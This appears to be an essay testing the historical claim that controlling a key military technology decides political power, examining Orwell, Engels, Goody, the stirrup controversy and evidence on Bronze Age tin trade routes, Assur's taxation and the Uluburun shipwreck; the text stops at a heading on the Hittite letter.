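# Bronze, iron, gunpowder and AI: the claim that controlling a key technology decides who holds power

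## The claim and the historians who made it

Many histories explain the rise and fall of states by the weapons people fought with, such as bronze swords, iron spearheads, Greek fire (an incendiary liquid that the Byzantine navy sprayed at enemy ships) and gunpowder. They usually conclude that whoever controlled the key technology of an age held power over everyone who lacked it. Control here means the power to decide who may have or use a technology. A ruler can hold this power through a mine, a trade route, a recipe, a group of skilled workers or a law.

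Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four steps:

1. A technology does its work better than anything rivals have.
2. One party controls it.
3. Rivals cannot get it, or an equal substitute, in time.
4. The party in control turns its advantage into power, by winning wars or by ruling people who would otherwise not obey.

The conclusion depends on every step being true. In popular retellings, writers tend to argue for the first step and assume the rest. But superb swords give a kingdom little advantage if its neighbours' smiths can make equally good ones.

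The claim also comes in two versions. In one, scarce technologies concentrate power, because if only a few people can afford the dominant weapon, those few will rule. In the other, cheap technologies disperse power, because a government must take more care with subjects who can arm themselves. Both versions assume that the number of people who have a say depends on the number who can use force effectively. To support the first, a historian has to show that someone kept the technology from others, while supporting the second requires showing that nobody could.

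### From museum cases to the atomic bomb

The habit of naming ages after materials began in Copenhagen with Christian Jürgensen Thomsen, who took charge of the Danish collection of antiquities in 1816. He had a mass of prehistoric objects and no written records to date them by, so he sorted them by the material of their cutting tools and weapons into ages of stone, bronze and iron. He then checked the order against objects found together in the same grave or hoard, and published the scheme in an 1836 guidebook. His three-age system was a method of dating and contained no theory of who ruled or why. But the labels remained in use, and they made it easy to treat each material as the cause of everything else that changed in its period.

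Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, argued that who ruled depended mainly on the economy that produced the weapons. In *Anti-Dühring* (1878) he attacked the philosopher Eugen Dühring, who held that political force came first and economic relations followed from it. Dühring used the example of Robinson Crusoe enslaving Friday with a sword. Engels asked where Crusoe got the sword, and pointed out that if Friday turned up one morning with a loaded revolver, the two men would change places. He concluded that force depends on weapons, and weapons on the capacity to make them. In his account of gunpowder, firearms took industry and money, which the townspeople of late medieval Europe had, so guns helped the towns, and the kings allied with them, against nobles in castles.

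V. Gordon Childe, an Australian archaeologist who read Marx closely, combined this reasoning with Thomsen's ages. In *What Happened in History* (1942) and other works, he treated each age as a stage of production with social consequences. Bronze was his main case of a scarce technology. Full-time smiths grew no food, and copper and tin usually came from a distance, so making bronze required a surplus to feed the smiths and support the transport of metal. Chiefs, temples and kings held that surplus, so bronze arms went to them and their followers. Childe thought cheap iron later made metal available to ordinary people.

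George Orwell made the best-known short statement of the claim in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay published in the weekly *Tribune* in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima. He thought the newspapers had neglected the most urgent question about the bomb, which was how hard it was to make. Allowing for exceptions, he proposed that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend towards despotism, while ages in which it is cheap and simple give ordinary people a chance. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as despotic weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. A simple weapon, he wrote, "gives claws to the weak", as long as there is no answer to it.

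Orwell's main evidence was the musket, which was fairly effective and could be made almost anywhere. He thought it made the American and French revolutions possible. The rifle that followed was more complex, but scores of countries could still make it and smugglers could carry it, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. After that, he argued, every advance in weapons favoured the industrial state. He counted five states able to wage war on the grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945. He expected the atomic bomb to continue the trend because building it took an enormous industrial effort. Two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another, would rule the rest of the world in a "peace that is no peace".

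The weak point of Orwell's rule is that it is about the cost of the weapon itself. A longbow was cheap to make, but drawing a heavy one well took years of practice, and the most famous longbowmen fought for English kings. A high cost also doesn't stop a rival who can pay it. Orwell reported the general opinion that the Russians would have the atomic bomb within a few years, and they tested one in 1949.

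Engels argues that gunpowder helped monarchs, while Orwell argues that it helped revolutionaries. Both can be right, because Engels had chiefly in mind the expensive siege cannon of the fifteenth century, and Orwell the cheaper flintlock musket of the eighteenth. "Gunpowder" is too broad a term to identify which weapon had which political effect, and "iron" and "bronze" are too broad in the same way.

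William McNeill, an American historian, shifted attention from weapons to how rulers obtained them. In *The Pursuit of Power* (1982) he argued that European rulers from the late Middle Ages bought soldiers and arms in a market that none of them controlled. A gunfounder who disliked one prince's terms could work for another. Rivalry between states kept demand high, private profit encouraged improvements, and no single government could stop the process. As a result, hardly anyone within Europe controlled a weapon for long. In China, by contrast, officials supervised merchants and arms makers more tightly. McNeill thought weapons mattered a great deal, but he gave almost as much weight to taxation, credit and drill as to guns.

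### Goody and the means of destruction

Jack Goody, a British anthropologist, applied the idea to precolonial West Africa. His *Technology, Tradition and the State in Africa* (1971) disagreed with scholars who described the region's kingdoms as feudal. European lords drew their power from private property in land, which was scarce. In most of West Africa land was plentiful, soils were poor and farmers had no plough, so a ruler gained little by owning fields. People were scarce, and Goody concluded that power over them came from horses, guns and other instruments of war, and above all from unequal access to them. He called these instruments the "means of destruction", a play on Marx's "means of production".

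Goody then compared weapons with forms of government. Anyone could make a bow, and many of the peoples who relied on it had no central ruler. In the savannah, states depended on cavalry. Horses there did no farm work and belonged to rulers and warriors. In Gonja, a kingdom in what is now northern Ghana, the founder Ndewuura Jakpa had a praise-name that meant "stallion", and the official in charge of the former capital was called "owner of the horse". Power in cavalry states tended to rest with a whole class of mounted nobles, since each could keep his own horses. Further south, in the forest, the tsetse fly spread a sleeping sickness that killed horses, so armies fought on foot. Guns reached forest kingdoms such as Asante and Dahomey through the coast, from European ships. A king could supervise that trade, as he could not with bow-making, and Goody connected this with the stronger central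 governments of the forest.

Orwell describes the musket in his essay as a democratic weapon, while Goody describes the gun in his book as helping a king to centralise power. The two accounts differ because local workshops could produce Orwell's musket, whereas West African kingdoms imported most of theirs, so where a weapon comes from can matter as much as its price.

Evidence from particular kingdoms fits Goody's pattern only partly. Oyo, a Yoruba kingdom in what is now south-western Nigeria, had a formidable cavalry, but the heavy expense of buying and keeping so many horses may have held back the growth of royal autocracy. The effects of guns also varied. On the upper Zambezi in the nineteenth century, they helped the Lozi monarchy restore its authority after the overthrow of the Kololo, who had usurped it. In the south of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, the warlord Msiri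 used guns to take ivory and slaves and to subdue the local population. But he came to depend on guns he could only import, his subjects rebelled, and his state collapsed after an officer of the Congo Free State killed him. Access to weapons is clearly part of the explanation in all three places, but knowing which weapons a state used would not have been enough to predict what type of state it was.

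### The stirrup debate

In 1962 the American historian Lynn White Jr. published *Medieval Technology and Social Change*, whose first chapter traced feudalism to the stirrup. Jessica Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* describes feudalism as an arrangement in which a lord granted land to a vassal in return for military service and an oath of loyalty. Most medievalists still used the term in 1962, and the origin of feudalism was one of the large questions of the field. Many now doubt that the word describes any single system.

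White started from a theory by Heinrich Brunner, a nineteenth-century German legal historian. Brunner had argued that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel turned to cavalry after fighting a Muslim army from Spain at Tours in 732, and that he seized church lands to support the horsemen. Brunner also noted that in 758 Martel's son Pepin demanded horses as tribute from the Saxons. White accepted most of this but, according to Sloan (1994) in *The Stirrup Controversy*, rejected the Muslim threat as the trigger. He therefore needed another explanation for the sudden demand for cavalry, and he found it in archaeology.

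White argued that a rider without stirrups strikes with the strength of his arm, whereas stirrups and a saddle that supports him in front and behind let him clamp a lance under his arm (a couched lance) and strike with the weight of the moving horse. In White's account, Martel recognised this advantage in the 730s, which his contemporaries had missed, and shifted his army from infantry to cavalry. Warhorses and armour were expensive, so he gave his fighters land to live on in return for military service. His successors then spread this system across much of Europe. As evidence, White cited changes in Frankish weapons, such as the disappearance of the throwing axe and the spread of longswords and of a heavy spear with side projections. He also cited changes in the words that Latin writers used for getting on a horse.

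The earliest major reply, Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton's review "Technical Determinism" (*Past & Present*, April 1963), challenged White's logic. Sawyer discussed the stirrup, and Hilton discussed White's similar argument about the plough. Their central objection was that the stirrup "made new methods possible, not inevitable". Even if White had every date right, he would still have to explain why the Franks used the stirrup as they did. White had conceded the point in his own book, where he wrote that a new device "merely opens a door", but readers better remembered his statement that few inventions had been so "catalytic" as the stirrup.

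White did not get every date right. In 1970 Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published separate articles that went back to the written and archaeological sources, and according to Hemming, Bachrach's point-by-point treatment quietened the debate. Bachrach found that Frankish military organisation continued from the Merovingian dynasty into the Carolingian one, whereas White's argument needed a break. He found no reason to connect the origins of feudalism with any plan by Martel to create a cavalry force, and he concluded that the stirrup came into use in the West only slowly. Cavalry was not the decisive arm under Martel and his sons. *Warfare and Society in the Carolingian Ostmark*, a study of the eastern frontier, notes that much Carolingian campaigning consisted of sieges and of operations in marshy country along rivers, where a massed charge was no use. Gassmann (2018) notes in *Combat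 Training for Horse and Rider in the Early Middle Ages* that the Franks fought entirely on foot at Tours.

Gassmann still accepts that cavalry mattered. He argues that European armies had used it continuously since late antiquity, and that in the rare pitched battles it often decided the outcome. But its manoeuvres required intensive practice by horse and rider, and so a lasting investment in people and organisation. This also counts against White, because if Frankish cavalry was already good and training had made it so, the stirrup did not create it and could not replace the training.

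Finds from further east have since shown that the Franks were not the first to use stirrups. In *On the Roman-Byzantine adoption of the stirrup once more*, Penn, Russell and Wilson (2021) describe an iron stirrup from Aphrodisias, in what is now western Turkey, which almost certainly dates from before 660. Byzantine soldiers had adopted stirrups by the late sixth century, and archaeologists have found hundreds in the graves of the Avars, a people of steppe origin who had settled in the Carpathian basin. Penn and colleagues suspect that the Byzantines drew on several sources and experimented a little themselves. Nobody controlled the stirrup, because any smith who saw one could copy it. Some of the Franks' neighbours had used it for more than a century before Martel supposedly recognised its value.

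Those neighbours are also the best test of cause and effect. Sloan, who set out his case on a medievalists' mailing list, observes that heavily armoured cavalry fought effectively without stirrups long before 700, and that after 700 armies outside Francia had armoured cavalry with stirrups but no feudalism. Anglo-Saxon England is a similar case, since its warriors knew of stirrups and still fought the Normans on foot at Hastings in 1066. Three centuries after the revolution White described, even the Norman horsemen were often throwing their lances or stabbing overhand with them, to judge by the Bayeux Tapestry.

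Experiments have tested one part of White's argument, that a rider needed stirrups to thrust with a heavy lance. In the 1980s Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, reconstructed the Roman cavalry saddle, which has four projecting horns that hold the rider in place. Ann Hyland, a historian and experienced rider, tried one on her own horse. Hemming considers their results conclusive proof that a rider can thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured the force of lance blows and found that stirrups added less than 30 per cent. No one has proposed that the lance rest founded a social order, although the lance rests and war saddles of the fifteenth century doubled the energy that reached the target.

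Stephen Morillo, a military historian, explains the dominance of mounted elites by weak government rather than the stirrup. Good infantry must drill in large numbers, which requires a government strong enough to assemble men and pay them. Where government is weak, the effective fighters are the sons of rural landowners, who grow up with horses and train in small groups of relatives and allies. Cavalry then looks dominant because the infantry is poor. Morillo cites comparable warrior elites in medieval Japan and China. He argues that the social order shaped the way of fighting, the reverse of White's claim, and his explanation accounts for more of the cases.

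A modest claim about the stirrup still holds. It made riders steadier and helped them mount during a fight, and it may have shortened the training of new cavalrymen. Penn and colleagues quote the historian Philip Rance's view that stirrups "probably made easier what was already possible". White's larger question also remains. In 2003 the historian Alex Roland reviewed the dispute and judged, as John Lienhard reports, that the critics had corrected White's errors and in doing so had reasserted the importance of his generalisation. Yet Hemming found the original thesis, nearly intact, in a well-regarded undergraduate textbook from 2021.

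### Technological determinism

Sawyer and Hilton accused White of what is now usually called technological determinism, the view that technology is the main cause of social and political change. The strongest form holds that a given technology pushes every society that adopts it towards the same arrangements. Hardly anyone defends that form, and historians mostly use the term as an accusation. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) says that military historians have generally avoided the concept, so they can make deterministic arguments without noticing.

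Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, offered a weaker version of the claim that is easier to defend. In a 2015 article he argued that the dispute between determinists and their opponents, who stress that people choose and shape their tools, is partly about scale. Historians who study one workshop or one reign closely will find choices, accidents and politics, but those who look across centuries and continents can find a pattern that none of the participants chose. Dafoe proposed that such patterns come from competition between societies, not from technology having a will of its own, and he called this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Societies can organise themselves and their technology in many ways, but some ways yield more wealth or military strength. Societies that adopt these survive and expand, while the others copy them, submit to them or disappear.

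Dafoe's version helps explain why armies with horsemen across Eurasia adopted the stirrup over a thousand years, but it explains almost nothing about Francia in the 730s. It is also less encouraging than it might seem for anyone who hopes to control a technology. The competitive pressure that rewards the first user also pushes every rival to copy, so an important technology is likely to spread, and the leader keeps its position only if something holds the others back. This mechanism has little force where competition is weak.

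### Five questions

Five questions break the claim into parts that evidence can settle, or at least narrow.

It matters whether someone controlled a technology through its source, a trade route, a recipe, the skilled workers or a law, because each kind of control fails in a different way. A trade route, for instance, gives control only if it includes a chokepoint, a place in the supply chain that few can bypass. Evidence of control would be a case of someone who wanted the technology and could not get it.

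To judge how much a weapon helped an army, we need to know its advantage in the sieges and marshes where armies fought, against opponents who adapted. A test on a range gives only an upper limit on that advantage.

What else did the technology need to be useful? These complements can include training, money, organisation, allies or further tools. Another is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and that neither the object nor the written recipe contains. It is easy to overlook because it leaves so little trace.

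A technology's lead time is the period from one party's first effective use of it until rivals have it or an equal substitute. The lead can end through diffusion, when the technology spreads by trade, imitation, migration, theft or independent invention, or through substitution, when rivals find another material or technique that does the same work.

Those who hold a technology may not be the ones who profit from it. The kings of Oyo, for example, had horses but had to keep paying for them.

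## Bronze and the tin trade

Bronze was Childe's main example of a scarce technology, and it is still the strongest ancient example of a material that a few people could have kept from everyone else, because tin was hard to get. Bronze is copper with about ten per cent tin. The tin makes the metal harder, easier to cast and more golden. Copper ores are widespread in Europe and western Asia, and every large state of the eastern Mediterranean had some within reach. Tin is more than thirty times rarer than copper in the Earth's crust, and most deposits were far from the cities that wanted it.

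The only tin deposits large enough to supply the big bronze-using societies of the second millennium BC are in western and central Europe and in Central Asia, according to *From Land's End to the Levant* (Williams, Montesanto and colleagues, 2025). Over the centuries Cornwall and Devon have produced about 2.5 million tonnes of tin, compared with 300,000 tonnes from the Erzgebirge on the German-Czech border, 150,000 from Iberia and 10,000 from Brittany and the Massif Central. Anatolia's tin deposits were small and poor. A smith in Babylon therefore used tin that had travelled a very long way and changed hands many times, and anyone along the route might have held it back.

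For much of the period, though, smiths could use copper containing some arsenic instead of tin bronze. Hammering hardens it, and it makes serviceable blades. By about 2200 BC tin bronze accounted for up to half of the excavated metalwork in some regions of West Asia, but people there still used arsenical copper alongside it. Britain switched completely to tin bronze around 2200 to 2100 BC, central Europe and Scandinavia by about 1800, and the Aegean and Egypt only between 1500 and 1300. By then Egypt's kings had ruled a unified state for more than 1,500 years and had built the pyramids, largely with copper tools, so a state could be powerful without much tin. Archaeologists have found no sign that Britain's lead of several centuries gave its people power over the Continent.

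### From bottleneck to chiefdom

The best modern argument for the political importance of bronze concerns trade routes. In 2015 the archaeologists Timothy Earle and Kristian Kristiansen, with several colleagues, proposed that the metal trade gave would-be leaders in Europe a new way to become rich. They start from the fact that regions differ in what they can easily supply. Once farmers and warriors everywhere want bronze, a region without copper or tin has to offer something else in exchange, and goods begin to move regularly over long distances.

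Mountains, rivers and coasts forced much of this traffic through a few narrow places, and a group that held one could demand payment for safe passage. Leaders could also take a share elsewhere along the chain if they owned a resource the trade needed, or if other people owed them labour. Either way, a leader gained a surplus from outside his own fields that he could spend on followers and weapons. Earle and Kristiansen saw a shift from resources that local groups held in common to wealth that individuals pursued through distant exchange. They concluded that "chiefdoms probably arose at mountain passes, river crossings, and other constriction points".

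The argument depends on how many alternative routes traders have. If they can take another valley at the same cost, the group in the first valley can charge them almost nothing. Earle, Kristiansen and their colleagues presented the argument as a model for later research to test.

In Neolithic Hungary, people built settlement mounds mostly in the fertile lowlands along the Tisza. During the Bronze Age, new mounds appeared in a line along the Danube. The bank of a large river is a poor place for a farming village, since half of the nearby land is across the water, but it is a good place to stop boats. Archaeologists have found metal hoards and graves with bronze objects at these sites.

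### Measuring the trade routes

In *The Dawn of Civilization* (2024), the economists Flückiger, Larch and two colleagues tested a version of this argument across the whole Old World. They divided the map into 10,970 cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. They then estimated Bronze Age transport costs by finding the relative costs that best explained where 3,744 metal objects ended up, using objects whose origin and findspot archaeologists know. They estimated that river transport cost twice as much as sea transport, and land transport six times as much as sea transport.

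They then worked out the cheapest path from every cell with farmland to the nearest known tin mine and the nearest known copper mine, using a list of 47 tin mines and 121 copper mines. Each cell $k$ received a score, which they call the transit index:

$$T_k=\sum_{m,f}\mathbf{1}[k\in P^*_{mf}]\times Crop_f$$

$P^*_{mf}$ is the least-cost path between mine $m$ and farming cell $f$. The term in bold equals one if that path crosses cell $k$ and zero otherwise, and $Crop_f$ is the area of cropland in cell $f$ in 3000 BC. A cell scores highly if metal would have passed through it to reach a lot of farmland.

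The economists compared these scores with the locations of 64 cities that had at least 10,000 inhabitants at some point before 1300 BC. The cities fall into 46 cells, or 0.42 per cent of the total. Doubling a cell's score is associated with a rise of 0.26 percentage points in its chance of containing a city, which is more than half of the average chance.

Cities might have led people to open mines and plough fields nearby, which could also produce this correlation. Flückiger and colleagues therefore built a second index from conditions that cities could not have changed. It uses the tin and copper deposits on modern geological maps, whether or not anyone ever mined them, and the plant growth that the climate of 3000 BC would have allowed. They used this index as an instrument, meaning they kept only the part of the original score that it predicts and checked whether that part still correlated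 with the presence of cities. It did, and the estimated effect was slightly larger. Fertile land did not explain the pattern, since among cells with equal transit scores, the more productive ones were less likely to have a city.

Rivers and coasts are a harder problem because they carry grain, people and armies as well as metal, so a place on the way to a mine is usually on the way to other places too. The result held when the economists adjusted for rivers, coasts, general accessibility and the trade in gold, silver and lead. They concede that some unmeasured feature of geography could still be responsible, so they also followed the same cells over time. Archaeological sites became more common in high-scoring cells between the Stone Age and the Bronze Age, with no such trend before then. The pattern also appears in a catalogue of more than 85,000 early Chinese sites, where doubling the score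 adds about 5 percentage points to a cell's chance of showing signs of urban life, against an average of 18 per cent. The economists estimate from the global data that the metal trade accounts for about a third of the Bronze Age increase in sites with signs of complex hierarchy. They call this estimate very crude, partly because it assumes that metalworking spread everywhere at the same time.

The European evidence is much weaker. Europe outside the south-east had no Bronze Age cities, so the economists treated graves containing bronze weapons as a sign of chiefs. They write in their introduction that doubling the number of metal paths through a cell makes such graves three times as likely, but their regression table implies an increase of about 1.8 percentage points on an average of 23 per cent.

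Their most relevant test of control distinguishes places that many traders pass through from places that are hard to avoid. For each cell they calculated the blockage cost, which is how much transport costs across the whole network would rise if nobody could pass through that cell. In their model, this is the most a ruler can tax, because traders will go around a ruler who charges more than the detour costs. A would-be king also has to pay guards and tax collectors, so no state forms where the maximum tax is too low to cover them. Traders may also gain if one king with a fixed rate takes less than a succession of bandits.

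When the economists entered both measures into the same regression, the effect of the transit index on cities fell by more than 60 per cent, and blockage cost explained much of what the index had explained before. In Europe the transit index was no longer statistically significant. Earle and Kristiansen's argument predicts this result, but it is only a correlation. The economists had no instrument that could separate the two measures, and one may simply contain less measurement error.

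### The problem of timing

The first cities and states of Mesopotamia and Egypt arose in the later fourth millennium BC. Williams and colleagues date the first sustained use of tin bronze in West Asia to around 3000 BC, and even then smiths used it only for certain types of object. Regular use of tin therefore began too late to have caused the first cities.

When Flückiger and colleagues split their index by metal, the copper routes had a statistically significant link with cities as early as the fourth millennium, while the tin routes had one only from the second half of the third. The data include few early cities, so the lack of an earlier link for tin is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the dates of the objects. The researchers suggest that the delay reflects the change from arsenical copper to tin bronze during the third millennium.

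That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens their theory for the earliest cities. Much of the theory's appeal comes from the distance between copper and tin deposits, which meant that people had to trade over long distances to make bronze. Arsenical copper needs no tin. The cities of southern Mesopotamia had no ores of their own and imported copper from Oman and from the mountains of Iran and Turkey, but copper had many more sources than tin, so buyers could more easily switch routes. The tin trade may well have helped the cities of the later third and second millennia to grow, but for the earliest cities the evidence supports at most a weaker claim about copper.

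### Rich graves at Başur Höyük

A cemetery in south-eastern Turkey shows how difficult it is to tell from metal grave goods whether the dead were rulers. Başur Höyük is a small settlement mound on the upper Tigris, beside a pass between the highlands and the Mesopotamian plain, and copper going south probably passed through it. Its 18 graves, dating from about 3100 to 2800 BC, held nearly 1,000 metal objects and around 100,000 beads. A single tomb contained more than 100 spearheads. Some of the people buried next to the main tombs had died violently, apparently as part of the funeral.

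Earlier publications compared these burials with the royal tombs of Ur. In *Inequality at the Dawn of the Bronze Age*, Wengrow, Hassett and colleagues (2025) argue that it is premature to identify them as royal. Most of the dead in the stone tombs and beside their entrances were between 12 and 16 years old, which would be unusual for a line of kings. Ancient DNA from six of them showed no close family relationships, although the samples were few and poorly preserved. The surrounding region then had villages and small towns, with few signs of ranking in daily life. Wengrow and colleagues tentatively suggest that the dead belonged to ranked groups of young people, and that extreme inequality existed in ritual long before it became a way of governing.

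At Arslantepe, some 400 kilometres to the west, people built a palace around 3300 BC. By around 3000 BC the palace had gone and the inhabitants lived in modest houses of wood and daub, yet they built a tomb and filled it with metal, including weapons. Burying the weapons may have been a way to stop anyone from using them to gain power over others.

The community at Başur Höyük was on a metal route, collected a great deal of metal and, as far as anyone can tell, did not have a king. This complicates the European part of *The Dawn of Civilization*, where a grave with a bronze weapon counts as evidence of a chief. The cemetery does not refute the European results, because the two cases are two thousand kilometres and many centuries apart, and the metal at Başur Höyük is copper-based and comes from the very beginning of the Bronze Age.

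### How Assur taxed tin

The clearest evidence that a city could live off the tin trade comes from Assur, on the Tigris in what is now northern Iraq, between about 1950 and 1750 BC. Archaeologists have recovered about 23,500 clay tablets from Kanesh, the Anatolian town where Assur's merchants had their main colony. Assur had fairly poor farmland and no tin. Its merchants bought tin that caravans had brought from the east through Susa, in south-western Iran. They loaded it onto donkeys with textiles and sold it in Anatolia, where a large farming population wanted bronze.

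Flückiger and colleagues cite estimates that about 1,500 donkeys travelled from Assur to Kanesh each year, carrying 15 tonnes of tin and 32,000 textiles. The tin alone sold for around two tonnes of silver, enough to support between two and four thousand people in Kanesh for a year. That much tin would have made 150 tonnes of bronze with a tin content of ten per cent.

Merchants paid taxes at every stage. On leaving Assur, a merchant paid 1/120 of the value of his goods and donkeys. The route to Kanesh cost him another 6 to 10 per cent, entry to the town 3 per cent, and leaving it for other parts of Anatolia 6 per cent, after which he paid further tolls to local rulers. Officials sealed the tin for sale before it left Assur, so the merchant carried a separate supply, the "hand-tin", to pay his expenses on the road. In return for the taxes, he got guarded roads and bridges. Anatolian kings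 did not own any of this tin either, but they drew a steady income from it.

The rates are low for a metal that Anatolian smiths could not easily get elsewhere, and the tablets suggest that smuggling was the reason. Merchants wrote to one another openly about smuggling routes, comparing the likely profit with the danger of fines or prison. When the price of tin fell in Kanesh, more of them took the risk. A ruler who raised his rates would have driven more merchants to smuggle, as the economists' model predicts. Assur's rulers seem to have preferred to attract trade. An inscription of one early ruler, Erishum I, records that he freed the trade in copper, tin and barley from tax.

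Assur also had more than a good location. Its merchants traded on their own account, backed by investors, written contracts and courts that enforced them, and they set up similar institutions in their colonies. These advantages are hard to see on a map of least-cost paths, but a rival town equally well placed on the Tigris would have needed all of them to compete.

Mari, a city on the Euphrates in modern Syria, was a centre for shipping tin to the west in the eighteenth century BC. Its archive includes a furious letter to the king of Ekallatum from the king of Qatna, a city some 400 kilometres west of Mari. The king of Qatna had sent two horses as a royal gift and received 20 minas of tin, about 10 kilograms, in return. He wrote that he would have been less angry to get nothing. So even a king could want more tin than he could get, although he was complaining about a stingy exchange between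 equals, and nobody had cut off his supply.

### Where the Uluburun tin came from

Around 1320 BC, a ship sank off Uluburun, on the south coast of Turkey, carrying ten tonnes of copper from Cyprus and one tonne of tin. The metal would have made 11 tonnes of bronze, enough for almost 5,000 swords. A cargo that large looks like a royal shipment. If a single state had controlled the tin supply, one might expect all the tin ingots to have the same origin.

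Chemists trace tin to its source by comparing the metal with ores. Tin and lead both have several isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different weights, in proportions that vary between ores. Lead is especially useful because tin ore contains a little uranium, which decays into particular lead isotopes at a known rate. When plotted, the lead isotope ratios of several ingots from the same source should fall along a line whose slope gives the geological age of the ore. Trace elements that survive smelting can further narrow the possible sources.

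In *Tin from Uluburun shipwreck shows small-scale commodity exchange fueled continental tin supply*, Powell, Frachetti and colleagues (2022) applied such methods to 105 of the ship's tin ingots. They assigned 68 to the Taurus Mountains of southern Turkey and 35 to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, over 3,000 kilometres east of the wreck, and could not place the other two. Most of the 35 have isotope values that would also fit Cornwall, but the researchers preferred Central Asia because many of the ingots contain a lot of tellurium, which is typical of ores that formed nearer the surface than Cornwall's. They also noted that most of these ingots are shaped like a stretched animal hide, as are copper ingots across a wide area that does not include the British Isles. Nine ingots have unusual tin isotopes that match the ore of Mushiston, a mine in Tajikistan.

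Williams and colleagues reached a different view by comparing tin ores from Cornwall, Devon and the Continent with ingots from several wrecks. Earlier researchers had not measured the lead isotopes and trace elements in European ores because tin ore hardly dissolves, but the team had new ways of dissolving it. Ingots from three wrecks off Israel, from about 1400 to 1300 BC, contained too much indium to have come from Iberia or France. That left south-west Britain and the Erzgebirge as the possible European sources. The lead in the Israeli ingots gave an age of 290 million years, which falls within the range for the granites of Cornwall and Devon (274 to 293 million years) but not for those of the Erzgebirge (318 to 323 million).

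The two teams disagree about where the Uluburun tin came from. Williams and colleagues find that the trace elements and tin isotopes of the ingots also fit Cornwall and Devon. They consider the lead evidence unreliable because the lead content ranges from 22 parts per million to 11.5 per cent, and added lead often masks the tiny amount that came with the tin. One ingot has pieces of a lead bar inside it, which suggests that somebody melted and recast the metal along the way. Powell and colleagues also think that lead got into many of the ingots, but they take it as a sign that smelters worked at Bolkardağ, a lead and silver mining centre in the Taurus. In 2023 Daniel Berger, one of Williams's co-authors, argued in a paper with other colleagues that Mushiston was not a source for the cargo.

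The British origin of the tin found off Israel is better established than the source of the Uluburun tin, which remains open. Several independent measurements support the British origin, and the lead in that tin is cleaner. The studies do not contradict each other about the trade as a whole, since ships on the same coast could easily have carried tin from different places.

Either answer makes central control of the source unlikely. The miners at Mushiston were probably seasonal herders who traded with lowland farmers, in a region where archaeologists have identified no state. Tin in Cornwall and Devon came from many small workings among farms. The best candidate for state control is the Taurus, which lay within the Hittite Empire. Tax records from the Hittite capital suggest that officials gathered tin in a provincial centre near the mines before sending it on. But even if Powell and colleagues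 are right about the Taurus, a third of the ship's tin came from beyond the empire's reach, so a customer the Hittites refused could have found another supplier.

Tin routes could also change. Written evidence for tin passing through Mesopotamia disappears by the sixteenth century BC, and after about 1500 southern Iraq seems to have relied mainly on melting down old bronze. If some of the Uluburun tin did come from Central Asia, it probably bypassed southern Mesopotamia. Buyers could therefore reduce their dependence on the trade by recycling, and sellers could change routes to avoid relying on any one city. Some scholars have nevertheless blamed a tin shortage for the later turn to iron.

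### Why the diggers stayed poor

The total quantity of tin traded is very uncertain. Williams and colleagues started from three well-studied copper mines, in Wales, Austria and Russia. Turning their copper into bronze would have taken about 25 tonnes of tin a year. More than 100 Bronze Age copper mines survive across Europe and the Mediterranean, so they speculatively estimated that 100 to 200 tonnes of tin were traded each year in the middle of the second millennium BC. If tin made up a tenth of the alloy, 200 tonnes would have yielded 2,000 tonnes of bronze a year. That is enough for about 900,000 swords at the rate Powell and colleagues used for the Uluburun cargo, though people also needed bronze for axes, sickles, cauldrons and pins. The Uluburun ship carried one tonne of tin, the largest ancient cargo of it ever found, which would have been 1 per cent of the year's trade or less.

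A trade this large would have been hard to close off, and digging the tin took few people. In AD 1200, using much the same methods, around 6,000 workers in south-west Britain produced 400 tonnes a year, and most of them were farmers who dug tin part-time. At that rate, 200 tonnes a year would have needed only about 3,000 workers.

Bronze Age Cornwall and Devon did not become powerful, partly because their tin was easy to produce. It lay in gravel under the valley floors, where people could dig it out without deep mines, then wash, crush and smelt it. Almost every valley that drained the tin-bearing rocks had some, so a chief who seized one valley and raised his price would have lost his customers to the next. Britain as a whole was very hard to replace as a source, but no one there could act for all of its tin producers.

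Distance further weakened the position of Britain's tin producers. There is no evidence of direct contact between Britain and the eastern Mediterranean in the second millennium BC, and the tin was probably traded many times along the rivers of France and the sea routes past Sardinia. The producers would have had little idea what their tin was worth in Egypt, and the final buyers did not know where it came from. As late as about 420 BC, the Greek historian Herodotus had heard of islands that supplied tin but could not say where they were.

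Judging by burials, wealth from the tin trade seems to have collected along the trade routes more than in Cornwall and Devon, where tin was produced. The roughly 5,000 Early Bronze Age cairns and barrows studied in those two counties seldom contain objects that point to distant connections. Such goods are far more common in the graves of Wessex, further east in southern England, and especially in Brittany, across the Channel. From about 1300 BC, settlements and rich burials multiplied between the Seine and the Yonne, where traders could cross between river systems. But burial customs may differ between regions for reasons unrelated to wealth, and Williams and colleagues say it remains unclear who took part in the early tin trade or profited from it.

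Başur Höyük shows that position on a route was not enough either. Assur prospered because traders would have lost money by going round it, and because it offered them protection, credit and courts that made the journey worthwhile. Tin producers in south-west Britain faced something similar only much later, in the Middle Ages, when Cornwall and Devon had a near-monopoly of European tin. The English crown made the tinners bring their metal to a few appointed towns for testing and stamping, and its officials collected a duty there before anyone could sell it.

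## Iron in the Near East

Iron ore was too widespread for anyone to tax at its source the way the English crown taxed Cornish tin. The Earth's crust contains about 54,000 parts per million of iron and 50 of copper. Ancient smelters could not use most iron-bearing rocks, but workable iron ore still occurred in many more places than copper or tin ore. A ruler who wanted to keep iron from his neighbours would have had to control the people who knew how to make it.

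Two famous stories describe a monopoly on iron-making. In one, the Hittites, whose empire covered much of Anatolia and northern Syria until about 1200 BC, kept the technique secret and armed themselves with a metal their enemies lacked. In the other, the Philistines, who lived on the coast of what is now southern Israel and Gaza, kept it from the Israelites in the hills. The stories often continue with iron becoming cheap and ordinary people getting hold of it. *Iron in Anatolia and the Nature of the Hittite Iron Industry* (Muhly, Maddin and colleagues, 1985) summarises the traditional view that iron weapons were better than bronze ones and much cheaper, so rulers could arm a large peasant infantry against aristocrats in chariots.

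### The Hittite letter

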